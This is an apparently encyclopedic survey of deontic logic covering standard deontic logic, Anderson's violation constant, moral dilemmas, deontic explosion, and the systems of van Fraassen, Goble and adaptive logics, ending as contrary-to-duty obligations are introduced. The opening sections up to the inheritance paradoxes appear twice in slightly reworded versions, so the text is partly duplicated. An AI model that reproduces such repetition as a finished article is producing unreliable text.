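# Conflicting obligations and contrary-to-duty reasoning in deontic logic

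## Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition, much as ordinary logic studies what follows from statements of fact. If you have to return a friend's car by noon, it follows that you may not keep it until the evening. This inference depends only on how "have to" and "may" are related. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". Philosophers built the first systems, and computer scientists later took them up, partly because an autonomous program that acts among other agents has to take norms into account whether it follows or breaks them, as Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues argued in *Deontic Logic* (2013).

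Two ordinary situations have caused deontic logic a great deal of trouble. Duties can conflict, as when someone has promised to be in two places at once. And some duties, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only because someone has broken another duty. For example, a driver ought not to dent a borrowed car, but a driver who does ought to pay for the repair. The best-known formal system handles both situations badly because of its basic design.

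### Three notions from one

Let A stand for any sentence, such as "the car is back by noon". Three operators turn it into a statement about norms: OA, "it is obligatory that A"; PA, "it is permitted that A"; and FA, "it is forbidden that A". Only one of them has to be basic. Writing ¬ for "not", one can start from O and define the other two:

- PA means ¬O¬A: A is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
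- FA means O¬A: A is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

We can equally well start from permission, as Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who launched the modern subject, did in *Deontic Logic* (1951). Theft is not permitted, so it is forbidden, and disobeying the law is forbidden, so obeying it is obligatory. A passenger in a smoking compartment may smoke or refrain from smoking, and von Wright called such acts morally indifferent. "Optional" is a safer word, since attending a meeting can be optional even when it matters whether one attends.

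The definitions copy those of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where A is possible when its opposite is not necessary. As a result, they count anything that is not prohibited as permitted. But before any legislature had considered whether a website may store its users' search data, the law had arguably neither permitted nor forbidden it. Broersen and colleagues call the old view of permission as the mere counterpart of obligation naive. The simple definitions are still enough to state conflicts and breaches, which primarily concern obligation.

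### The axioms of standard deontic logic

The letters in von Wright's paper stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than sentences. He therefore could not write "A is obligatory, and A does not happen" as a formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. Others soon applied the operators to whole sentences, and this change, together with one extra rule, produced what is now called standard deontic logic (SDL).

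The name "standard deontic logic" is a little misleading. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara, in their chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), think that most researchers would reject at least one of the system's theorems on some prominent reading of O. Researchers still use it as the benchmark when they describe how their own systems differ.

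SDL adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic (→ stands for "if … then"):

- **K:** O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- **D:** OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem, then OA is a theorem.

In the vocabulary of modal logic this is the system KD.

Axiom D matters most in what follows. Von Wright had already defended an equivalent principle by appealing to usage. He thought speakers would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. This is weak support, because a person who has made two incompatible promises may well want to describe an act in nearly those terms.

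Necessitation, which looks odder but matters less, makes every logical truth obligatory, so it is obligatory that the car is either back or not back. Von Wright did not accept this as a matter of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) includes a sharper objection, that SDL makes it impossible for there to be no obligations, although there were presumably none before the universe had any rational agents. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits, but they keep it because it places SDL in a family of modal logics whose mathematics is well understood.

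Two further principles follow, and most of the later disputes turn on them.

*Inheritance* is the principle that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A → B), and K then gives OA → OB.

*Agglomeration* is the principle that OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B), where ∧ stands for "and". Because A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a theorem of propositional logic, inheritance gives OA → O(B → (A ∧ B)). K then gives OA → (OB → O(A ∧ B)).

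Agglomeration seems unproblematic when the duties are compatible. Someone who must feed the cat and must lock the door must do both. Counterexamples to inheritance appeared early. In Ross's paradox, it is obligatory to mail a letter, so by inheritance it is obligatory to mail it or burn it, since mailing it logically implies doing one or the other. Someone who burns the letter can then claim to have fulfilled an obligation. The related Good Samaritan paradox starts from the duty to help a man who has been robbed. "Jones helps Smith, and Smith has been robbed" implies "Smith has been robbed", so inheritance makes the robbery obligatory.

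Defenders of inheritance reply that the weaker statement about the letter is true but misleading, because nobody who knows that the letter must be posted would bother to report only that it must be posted or burned. They reply to the robbery example that the duty to help is conditional on the robbery having taken place, so O(A ∧ B) was the wrong formula. The second reply seems to me more instructive, because it moves the difficulty from inheritance to conditional duties, which SDL cannot express well.

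## Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition, much as ordinary logic studies what follows from statements of fact. If you have to return a friend's car by noon, it follows that you may not keep it until the evening. This inference depends only on how "have to" and "may" relate to each other. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". Philosophers built the first systems. Computer scientists later took them up, partly because an autonomous program that acts among other agents has to take norms into account whether it follows or breaks them, as Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues argued in *Deontic Logic* (2013).

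Two ordinary situations have caused much trouble in deontic logic. Duties can conflict, as when someone has promised to be in two places at once. Some duties also apply only because someone has broken another duty. For example, a driver who dents a borrowed car ought to pay for the repair, although drivers ought not to dent borrowed cars. Logicians call the duty to pay a contrary-to-duty obligation. The best-known formal system handles both situations poorly because of its basic design.

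### Three notions from one

Let A stand for any sentence, such as "the car is back by noon". Three operators turn it into a statement about norms: OA, "it is obligatory that A"; PA, "it is permitted that A"; and FA, "it is forbidden that A". Only one of them has to be basic. Writing ¬ for "not", one can start from O and define the other two:

- PA means ¬O¬A: A is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
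- FA means O¬A: A is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

Deontic logic can start equally well from permission, as Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who launched the modern subject, did in *Deontic Logic* (1951). Theft is not permitted, so it is forbidden. Disobeying the law is forbidden, so obeying it is obligatory. Von Wright called an act morally indifferent if both doing it and not doing it are permitted, such as smoking in a smoking compartment. "Optional" is a safer word, since attending a meeting can be optional without being a matter of indifference.

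The definitions copy those of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where A is possible when its opposite is not necessary. They therefore treat anything that is not prohibited as permitted. But before any legislature had considered whether a website may store its users' search data, the law had arguably neither permitted nor forbidden it. The old view that permission is merely the counterpart of obligation is naive, according to Broersen and colleagues. Conflicts and breaches mainly concern obligation, however, and the simple definitions are enough to state them.

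### The axioms of standard deontic logic

In von Wright's paper, the letters stood for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, not sentences. He therefore could not write "A is obligatory, and A does not happen" as a formula, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. Others soon applied the operators to whole sentences, and this change, together with one extra rule, produced what is now called standard deontic logic (SDL).

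The name "standard deontic logic" is a little misleading. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara, in their chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), think that most researchers would reject at least one of the system's theorems on some prominent reading of O. Researchers still use it as a benchmark when describing how their own systems differ.

SDL adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic (→ stands for "if … then"):

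- Axiom K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- Axiom D: OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, then OA is a theorem.

In the vocabulary of modal logic this is the system KD.

Of the axioms, D matters most for conflicts. Von Wright already had an equivalent principle, which he defended by appealing to usage. He thought speakers would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. This is weak support, because a person who has made two incompatible promises may well want to say something very close to that.

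Necessitation looks odder but causes fewer problems. It makes every logical truth obligatory, including that the car is either back or not back. Von Wright declined to accept this as a matter of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) includes the sharper objection that SDL rules out a time without obligations, though there were presumably none before the universe contained rational agents. Few defend the rule on its merits, but logicians keep it because it places SDL in a family of modal logics whose mathematics they know well.

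Two principles that later systems dispute are theorems here, and the proofs are short.

*Inheritance* is the principle that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. To derive it, suppose A → B is a theorem. Necessitation gives O(A → B), and K then gives OA → OB.

*Agglomeration* is the principle that OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B), where ∧ stands for "and". The formula A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a theorem of propositional logic. Inheritance gives OA → O(B → (A ∧ B)), and K then gives OA → (OB → O(A ∧ B)).

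Agglomeration seems plausible when duties are compatible, since someone who must feed the cat and must lock the door must do both. Inheritance met counterexamples early. In Ross's paradox, it is obligatory to mail a letter. Mailing it implies mailing it or burning it, so by inheritance it is obligatory to mail it or burn it, and someone who burns the letter fulfils that second obligation. In the related Good Samaritan paradox, Jones has a duty to help Smith, the victim of a robbery. If the content of that duty is "Jones helps Smith, and thieves have robbed Smith", it implies "thieves have robbed Smith", so inheritance makes the robbery obligatory.

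Defenders of inheritance reply that the weaker statement about the letter is true but misleading, because nobody who knows that the letter must be posted would report only that someone must post it or burn it. In the robbery case, they say that the duty to help is conditional on the robbery, so O(A ∧ B) is the wrong formula. If they are right about the robbery, the problem is that SDL has no good way to express conditional duties, rather than that it accepts inheritance.

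### Ideal worlds and the actual one

The usual interpretation of SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a non-empty set of worlds that are ideal relative to it, in which everything obligatory at the first world holds. OA is true at a world when A is true in all the worlds ideal relative to it, PA when A is true in at least one of them, and FA when A is true in none. Axiom D follows because if A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would be true in at least one ideal world, and no world contains a contradiction.

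In a model with three worlds, a borrower returns a car by noon with a full battery in the first, returns it by noon with the charge it had before in the second, and keeps it all day in the third. If the first two worlds are ideal relative to the third, then at the third world returning the car by noon is obligatory, because it happens in every ideal world. Keeping it past noon is forbidden, and returning it with a full battery is optional.

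The third world is not one of its own ideal worlds, which shows how obligation differs from necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but the matching principle for obligation, OA → A, would require every world to be ideal by its own standards, and people do keep cars past noon. Nor does an act become permissible by happening. SDL can therefore describe a violation simply and consistently as OA ∧ ¬A.

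SDL also does not prove O(OA → A), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", a weaker principle that sounds more attractive. Suppose that only world 2 is ideal from world 1, only world 3 is ideal from world 2, and world 3 is ideal from itself. Let A be true at world 3 and false at world 2. A is then obligatory but false at world 2, so OA → A is false there. Since world 2 is the only world ideal from world 1, O(OA → A) is false at world 1. In SDL, agents in an ideal world fulfil the obligations in force in our world, but they may break further obligations that hold in theirs. Logicians who dislike this result add the principle as an axiom.

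### Anderson's violation marker

In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to do without a basic notion of obligation. He took ordinary necessity, written □, and added one constant, V, for "a violation has occurred". Obligation then becomes a defined notion:

OA means □(¬A → V).

A is obligatory when its failure necessarily brings about a violation (V). The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition, with a constant for "all normative demands are met" in place of V. The scheme needs one substantive assumption, that violation is not inevitable (¬□V).

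That assumption rules out conflicting obligations, as axiom D does. Suppose A and ¬A are both obligatory. Then ¬A necessarily leads to V, and A necessarily leads to V. One of the two must be the case, so V is inevitable. A conflict of obligations is therefore a situation in which V cannot be avoided, and Anderson's system assumes that it always can be. The same assumption yields a version of "ought implies can", because if an obligatory A were impossible, its failure would be certain, and so would V.

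With only the minimal logic for □, the theorems about O are exactly those of SDL. Most people who use the reduction also require that whatever is necessary is true. They can then infer V from OA and ¬A, so the marker V is true whenever an obligation is breached. They can also prove O(OA → A), which is not a theorem of SDL.

The meaning of V is less clear than its logical role. Anderson first thought of it as a penalty, and Smiley (1963), in *Relative necessity*, reports the definition in those terms: an obligatory action is one whose omission entails the sanction. But some obligations can be broken without anyone having a right to punish the breach. Reading V as "someone has broken an obligation" avoids this problem but makes the definition of obligation circular. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, gave a formal reason to accept that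 reading anyway. He used the opposite constant, "the good thing", and added quantification over propositions. For a wide range of Andersonian systems, he proved that this constant is equivalent to "every obligatory proposition is true". Its negation is therefore equivalent to "some obligation is unfulfilled".

The reduction therefore fails as an explanation of what obligation is, but it remains useful as a technique. It turns a question about norms into a question about whether a marked state is avoidable, which suits logics of action and computer programs. However, the single marker V indicates only that something has gone wrong, not which obligation was breached or how serious the breach is.

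### Violation, override and conflict

A broken obligation and a cancelled one can look the same to an observer, because in both cases somebody was supposed to do something and did not do it. The obligation was broken only if it was still in force at the time.

A *violation* occurs when an agent does not fulfil an obligation that is in force. For example, the borrower commits a violation by keeping the car until evening without an excuse.

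An *override* occurs when a stronger or more specific norm takes precedence over an obligation, so that not fulfilling the obligation is not a violation. Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend for lunch, but your child starts to choke and you rush to the hospital. You may owe the friend an explanation, but you have not done wrong by missing lunch.

A *conflict of obligations* occurs when an agent can fulfil each of two or more obligations but not all of them together. For example, you have promised Jones that you will meet him now, and promised Smith that you will not meet Jones now. If neither promise overrides the other, the conflict is a *moral dilemma*, and you violate an obligation whatever you do. The lunch and the hospital also conflict in this sense, but that conflict can be resolved.

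Violation and override are easy to confuse when a general rule is paired with a conditional one. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives two examples with nearly the same wording. In the first, one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. Someone who kills gently has still violated the general rule. In the second, one ought not to kill the dog Fido, but if Fido is attacking a child, one ought to kill Fido. Someone who kills Fido in that situation violates nothing, because the attack creates an exception. It would therefore be a mistake for a logic to treat the gentle killing as an exception or the killing of Fido as a violation.

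SDL can state only the first of these situations. It cannot rank obligations, so its user must decide in advance that the hospital takes priority and leave the lunch out. A defender can answer that O was only meant to cover what one ought to do all things considered. This answer handles the lunch but not two promises of equal weight, because OA and O¬A contradict each other under axiom D. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) starts from the complaint that SDL treats a conflict in someone's situation as a contradiction in the description of it. Deleting D is not enough, since the remaining principles then make everything obligatory as soon as one such conflict arises.

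Both difficulties arise because SDL defines obligation by what holds in ideal worlds, where agents fulfil every obligation that holds in the actual world and no two of those obligations conflict. SDL can represent the actual world as less than ideal, but it cannot rank the ways of falling short. It therefore gives wrong results about what a person ought to do after violating an obligation, as Chisholm's paradox shows.

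## Moral dilemmas and logics that tolerate them

Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. He thought both that he ought to go and that he ought to stay. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus described a simpler case, which Lou Goble retells in a chapter of the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues. Twins are in mortal danger, and someone can save either but not both.

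Someone who doubts that there are moral dilemmas can say that one of the student's duties outweighs the other and the student does not know which. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* discusses Thomas Nagel's answer that moral claims come from different sources of value, which we cannot always compare. The case of the twins leaves less room for doubt, because a single principle, "save people in danger", produces both duties with equal strength. Ranking moral principles by importance does not resolve this conflict, since a principle cannot override itself.

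### Guilt, regret and consistent rules

Bernard Williams did much to start the modern debate with *Ethical Consistency* (1965), which compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true, and settles on one, has no reason to regret abandoning the other, but a desire she does not act on can persist as regret for what she gave up. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. He later used the example of Agamemnon, who was obliged to sacrifice his daughter and obliged not to. Fives (2024) explains that, on the view Williams opposed, one of these demands is defeated and cancelled, so Agamemnon faced no real dilemma.

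Other philosophers based an argument on the feeling that remains. Sartre's student will rightly feel guilty about his mother if he joins the Free French, and about the war if he stays. As Nair (2015) puts the premise in *Moral dilemmas*, guilt is appropriate only for someone who ought to have acted differently, so the student does wrong whichever he chooses.

Marcus addressed a different worry, that a moral code which produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), she called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. Suppose a defence lawyer must keep her clients' confidences and must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. These rules conflict whenever a client lies under oath, but they are consistent by Marcus's definition because there is a possible world in which no client does.

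The rules are consistent by this definition, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, this is one reason many philosophers still want a theory without dilemmas. They expect a moral theory to guide people's actions, and a theory that requires two incompatible acts does not.

### Two replies

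Opponents of dilemmas answer the argument from guilt by separating guilt from regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she need not think she has done anything wrong. Guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt, and not just regret, is therefore assuming that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

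Even real guilt may be poor evidence that someone has broken an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled shoots out under his car. The driver is not at fault, but he feels something very like guilt, and we would think less of him if he calmly declared that he owed the parents nothing. People who cause great harm seem to feel this way whether or not they have broken an obligation.

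The case of the twins needs a different reply, because neither twin seems to have the stronger claim. Opponents say that the rescuer's duty is disjunctive. She ought to save one twin or the other, and she fulfills this duty completely by saving either. We usually think about charity in the same way, and don't fault a donor who can afford only one large gift for choosing one good cause over another. A rescuer who saves neither twin still violates the disjunctive duty.

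The reply works less well when every option is forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. "She ought to save one or the other" may be the right advice, but if she follows it, she may still have broken an obligation to the other child.

Neither argument is conclusive. The argument from guilt is weak because it depends on a description of the student's feelings that only a believer in dilemmas has to accept. The disjunctive reply shows only that someone could describe the twins' case without a dilemma. But logicians have reason to study conflicts whether or not moral dilemmas exist, since statutes, orders and promises conflict in any case. W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties allows that a final verdict never contains a conflict, but even someone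 who accepts this has to reason about the conflicting claims that go into the verdict.

### Two arguments that dilemmas are impossible

Logic itself seems to rule dilemmas out. Let ◇A mean that A is possible, in whatever sense of "can" is relevant.

1. OA: the agent ought to do A.
2. OB: the agent ought to do B.
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B): the agent cannot do both.
4. O(A ∧ B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. ◇(A ∧ B), from 4 by "ought implies can".

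Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Line 3 just describes the situation, so one has to give up line 1, line 2, agglomeration or "ought implies can".

Opponents of dilemmas reject line 1 or line 2. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argued that the usual reasons for believing in dilemmas are insufficient and that an adequate moral theory must exclude them. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman have treated the principles as conceptual truths, so they must reject the dilemma. In the twins' case, the disjunctive reply makes both lines false, since the rescuer has no duty to save either twin in particular.

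E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can", treating dilemmas as counterexamples to it. But if dilemmas are the only counterexamples, those who accept dilemmas and those who accept the principle are at a standoff. Another possible counterexample is a man who gambles away the money he owes. He can no longer pay, but many people would say that he still ought to. A defender of the principle will answer that he ought to have kept the money, and that his duty now is to do what he can.

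Williams and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration. They can therefore say that the agent can do each thing she ought to do but cannot do them all, often only because of bad luck. Other words of advice, such as "sensible", seem to behave the same way. It may be sensible to take one painkiller and sensible to take another, but dangerous to take both. An opponent can reply that the sensible course is to take one or the other, which is the disjunctive answer again.

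The argument also works without agglomeration and "ought implies can", but it then requires a slightly stronger form of inheritance. In this form, if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it logically entails or makes unavoidable in the circumstances.

1. OA.
2. OB.
3. □(A → ¬B): doing A necessarily means not doing B.
4. O¬B, from 1 and 3 by inheritance.
5. ¬O¬B, from 2 by axiom D.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends this version to opponents of dilemmas because its principles are more plausibly true by virtue of what "ought" means. Axiom D, for instance, follows if whatever is obligatory is permitted and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. But D directly rules out an act's being both obligatory and forbidden, so a believer in dilemmas who has accepted the argument up to line 4 will see no reason to accept D, and can also question the simple definition of permission. The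 argument shows what believers in dilemmas must give up, but it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

### Deontic explosion

A logic that allows conflicts must therefore reject axiom D. Lemmon's proposal amounts to deleting D from SDL. This also removes "ought implies can", which is equivalent to D given agglomeration and inheritance. A conflict is then no longer a contradiction, but the result is hardly better. Let A be "the student joins the Free French" and B be any statement, such as "the student burns down the town hall".

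1. OA, by assumption.
2. O¬A, by assumption.
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
4. (A ∧ ¬A) → B, a theorem of propositional logic, in which a contradiction implies everything.
5. O(A ∧ ¬A) → OB, from 4 by inheritance.
6. OB, from 3 and 5.

So the student ought to burn down the town hall, and by the same proof with ¬B in place of B, he also ought not to. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. The proof uses agglomeration, inheritance and the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything, and different logicians block it by rejecting or restricting different ones of these three principles.

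Simply making the logic weaker is easy. The difficulty is to stop the explosion without also losing ordinary inferences, and the usual test is an example that John Horty made prominent and Goble named the Smith argument. Writing ∨ for "or", F for "Smith fights in the army" and S for "Smith performs alternative service", it runs:

- O(F ∨ S): Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service.
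- O¬F: Smith ought not to fight in the army.
- Therefore OS: Smith ought to perform alternative service.

The first premise might come from the law and the second from Smith's religious convictions. The conclusion seems plainly right. In SDL, agglomeration gives O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F), and inheritance then gives OS, since (F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F implies S.

Explosion can take the same form. Suppose the student ought to join and ought not to join. From OA, inheritance gives O(A ∨ B), so he ought to join or burn down the town hall. Since he also ought not to join, it follows by Smith's reasoning that he ought to burn down the town hall. A logic with full inheritance therefore cannot accept every argument of Smith's form without explosion. It has to accept Smith's argument and reject the student's, although their premises are written the same way.

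### Giving up agglomeration

Van Fraassen (1973) began with a simple account based on commands. OA holds if there is a command in force that the agent can carry out, and carrying it out requires A to be true. Two commands can then require incompatible things, but no single command requires both, so O(A ∧ ¬A) never arises and the proof of explosion stops at line 3.

In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003), Goble reached the same logic, which he calls P, by ranking possible worlds. OA is true if A holds at some world and at every world at least as good as that one. If the ranking is reflexive and transitive, and any two worlds are comparable, meaning one is at least as good as the other, the result is SDL. If some worlds are not comparable, the result is P.

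For example, Sartre's student joins the Free French in one world, stays with his mother in another, and does neither in a third. The third world is worse than the other two, which are not comparable with each other. No other world is at least as good as the one where he joins, so he ought to join. Likewise, he ought to stay. He has no duty to do both, because there is no world where he does both. If he does not burn down the town hall in any of these worlds, he has no duty to do that either.

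In the twins case, by contrast, the worlds where the rescuer saves one twin seem to be comparable and equally good. If so, "she ought to save the first twin" is false, because an equally good world exists where she saves the second, but "she ought to save one or the other" is true. The ranking thus supports the disjunctive reply. Anyone who wants to treat the case as a dilemma has to deny that the two rescues are equally good, which is implausible for twins.

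Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, avoids this by using several rankings of worlds at once. One ranking might represent the first twin's claim and another the second's. "Ought" then has a weaker sense, obligatory by at least one ranking, and a stronger sense, obligatory by every ranking. In the weaker sense, the rescuer ought to save the first twin and she ought to save the second. In the stronger sense, she ought to save one or the other. If each ranking compares all the worlds it covers and is reflexive and transitive, the stronger "ought" obeys SDL and the weaker one obeys P. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can find their "ought" in this account, but it does not settle which one morality uses.

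P does not validate the Smith argument. Suppose Smith fights in one world, neither fights nor serves in a second, and serves in a third. The first and second worlds are not comparable, and the third is worse than the second. The first world makes it true that he ought to fight or serve, and the second makes it true that he ought not to fight. But he has no duty to serve, because the only world where he serves is worse than one where he does not. The two premises hold because of different worlds, and without agglomeration P cannot combine them. With several rankings, the conclusion does follow if one premise is obligatory by every ranking, but in Smith's case the law and his conscience support different premises.

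Van Fraassen himself thought the simple account too weak. On his more elaborate account, OA holds if there is a set of commands that the agent can obey together and that jointly require A. If Smith is under the commands "fight or serve" and "do not fight", he can obey both, and together they require him to serve, so OS holds.

Yet the Smith argument is still not valid. Suppose that the commands are "fight" and "do not fight". The first makes it true that Smith ought to fight or serve, since fighting implies fighting or serving. The second makes it true that he ought not to fight. Both premises hold, but no set of commands that he can obey together requires him to serve. Van Fraassen's revised account thus separates Smith from the student who burns down the town hall, but only for someone who knows which obligations come directly from a command and which are inferred. That information is in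 the norm base but not in the two "ought" sentences. Input/output logic later made the distinction between given norms and derived obligations basic.

Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan (2000) got a similar result by regulating the order of the steps. In their two-phase logic, a reasoner first combines obligations that are jointly possible, and only then draws weaker conclusions. Smith's argument follows this order, so it is allowed. The student's argument is blocked because it starts by weakening "join" to "join or burn down the town hall". Goble objects in Gabbay and colleagues that Smith could also have started by weakening. From "he ought not to fight" he could infer "he ought either not to fight or to serve", O(¬F ∨ S), and combining this with O(F ∨ S) gives OS. If the conclusion follows from the premises, it is hard to see why this route to it should be bad reasoning.

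### Agglomeration only for compatible duties

Mathieu Beirlaen defends Williams's view of moral conflict but finds the wholesale rejection of agglomeration too crude. Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* proposes making the principle depend on "ought implies can" instead. The most direct way to formalize this condition is to allow the step from OA and OB to O(A ∧ B) whenever A ∧ B is possible. This rule handles Smith well, because he can obey both of his premises, and it never yields O(A ∧ ¬A).

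However, the condition is too easy to satisfy if the logic keeps full inheritance. Suppose OA and O¬A both hold, and let B be any possible proposition.

1. O(A ∨ B), from OA by inheritance.
2. O(¬A ∨ B), from O¬A by inheritance.
3. O((A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ B)), from 1 and 2, because both can be true together if B is true.
4. OB, because the formula inside O in line 3 is equivalent to B.

Everything possible is now obligatory, including burning down the town hall. The condition requires the two duties to be compatible, but doesn't account for both having come from a conflict. Any repair along these lines must also address inheritance.

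### Restricting inheritance

Dropping inheritance entirely prevents explosion, but it also blocks many other inferences. Smith's premises give O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F), which is equivalent to O(¬F ∧ S). He ought to refrain from fighting and perform alternative service, but it does not follow that he ought to perform alternative service. Similarly, if a guest ought to tell a joke and sing a song, it does not follow that the guest ought to tell a joke.

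Goble therefore proposed to restrict inheritance rather than abandon it. If A logically implies B and A is unconflicted (OA and O¬A do not both hold), then OA implies OB. The student's duty to join is conflicted, so it does not imply a duty to join or burn down the town hall. The original proof of explosion also fails, because necessitation makes ¬(A ∧ ¬A) obligatory, like every other logical truth. The impossible duty in line 3 is therefore conflicted too, and nothing further follows from it.

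In this logic, the Smith argument needs one extra premise, that it is permissible for Smith to refrain from fighting and perform alternative service. The premise is reasonable, since anyone who hears the story assumes it. It also makes explicit the difference between Smith and the student.

The restriction causes trouble when a conflict affects only part of what someone ought to do. Goble gives the example of Roberts, who ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, but also ought to not pay federal taxes and to volunteer with the homeless. These duties conflict over taxes, but it still seems to follow that Roberts ought to register and that he ought to volunteer. The restricted rule cannot yield both conclusions, because the conflict over taxes makes at least one of the two combined duties conflicted as a whole. In Gabbay and colleagues' volume, Goble wrote that he had become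 less optimistic about these systems and admitted that the restriction has little to recommend it except that it stops explosion.

Another option is to keep both agglomeration and inheritance but adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This stops the proof of explosion at line 4. But paraconsistent logics must also reject the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", since it would make contradictions imply everything again. The Smith argument is the same inference with an O in front of each sentence, so it becomes invalid too. Defenders of these logics reply that the argument tacitly assumes that "Smith does not fight" is not both true and false. Probably no one who finds the argument convincing has assumed this.

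### Applying a principle until it causes trouble

Under Goble's restricted rule, the reasoner must specify which duties are unconflicted. Adaptive logics treat duties as unconflicted by default and drop that assumption when the premises show otherwise. Diderik Batens did the most to develop the general method, and Joke Meheus and others applied it to conflicting obligations.

An adaptive logic has a weak base logic, whose rules always apply, and a list of abnormalities, which here are mainly conflicts of the form OA ∧ O¬A. Further rules apply on condition that certain abnormalities are absent. Each line of a proof records the conditions on which it depends. With Goble's restricted logic as the base, the Smith argument looks like this:

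1. O(F ∨ S), a premise, with no condition.
2. O¬F, a premise, with no condition.
3. O(¬F ∧ S), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration, with no condition.
4. OS, from 3 by inheritance, on condition that ¬F ∧ S is unconflicted.

There is no reason in the premises to think that the condition fails, so line 4 stands, and Smith no longer needs the extra premise about permission. If the student tries to infer that he ought either to join or to burn down the town hall, that line depends on "join" being unconflicted. It is conflicted under his premises, so he has to withdraw the line and everything that depends on it.

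The choice of base matters in cases like Roberts's. A version that starts from the restricted logic still cannot derive both of his duties. One that starts from P, with full inheritance, and applies agglomeration conditionally can derive both, and it can also handle Goble's Thomas case, which combines Smith's and Roberts's. Thomas ought to pay taxes and either fight or perform alternative service, and he also ought neither to pay taxes nor to fight. Inheritance extracts "fight or serve" from one duty and "do not fight" from the other. Agglomeration can then combine these parts only if they are unconflicted. The conflict about taxes does not affect them, so they can be combined, and it follows that Thomas ought to perform alternative service.

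This is the best result on the test arguments of any approach described here, apart from a version of the command-based account that first breaks combined commands into their parts. Adaptive logics also agree exactly with SDL when the premises contain no conflict.

Adaptive logics have two drawbacks. First, new information can remove old conclusions. Suppose we add that Smith ought not to perform alternative service. The premises now imply that either S or ¬F ∧ S is conflicted, without settling which, so line 4 must be withdrawn. Goble thinks this is a mistake. He would keep the conclusion that Smith ought to serve and add that Smith now has a conflict about service as well. Second, Goble objects more generally that adaptive logics treat conflicts as abnormal, inferring ¬O¬A from OA until something shows otherwise, although conflicts are an ordinary part of life.

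The general objection seems too strong. It is sensible to assume that two duties are compatible until one learns otherwise, and doing so does not commit anyone to the view that conflicts are rare or unreal. The example of Smith is more worrying, because a person who wants a full list of the obligations he may break will find the duty to serve missing from it.

The other drawback of an adaptive logic is that a reasoner may have to withdraw a line of a proof, restore it when further steps show that the suspected conflict lies elsewhere, and later withdraw it again. A finished proof in SDL is enough to establish its conclusion, but to finally establish a conclusion in an adaptive logic, one must also show that every extension of the proof that removes it can be extended further to restore it.

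## Duties that apply after a breach: Chisholm's paradox

Sartre's student had to break an obligation whatever he did. People more often break obligations they could have kept, and then need to know what they should do. Contrary-to-duty obligations, like the duty to pay for a dent in a borrowed car, apply only if someone violates a *primary obligation*, meaning one that does not presuppose any breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives other everyday examples. If you have hurt a friend, you should apologise. If you return a library book late, you must pay a fine. If you are guilty, you should confess.

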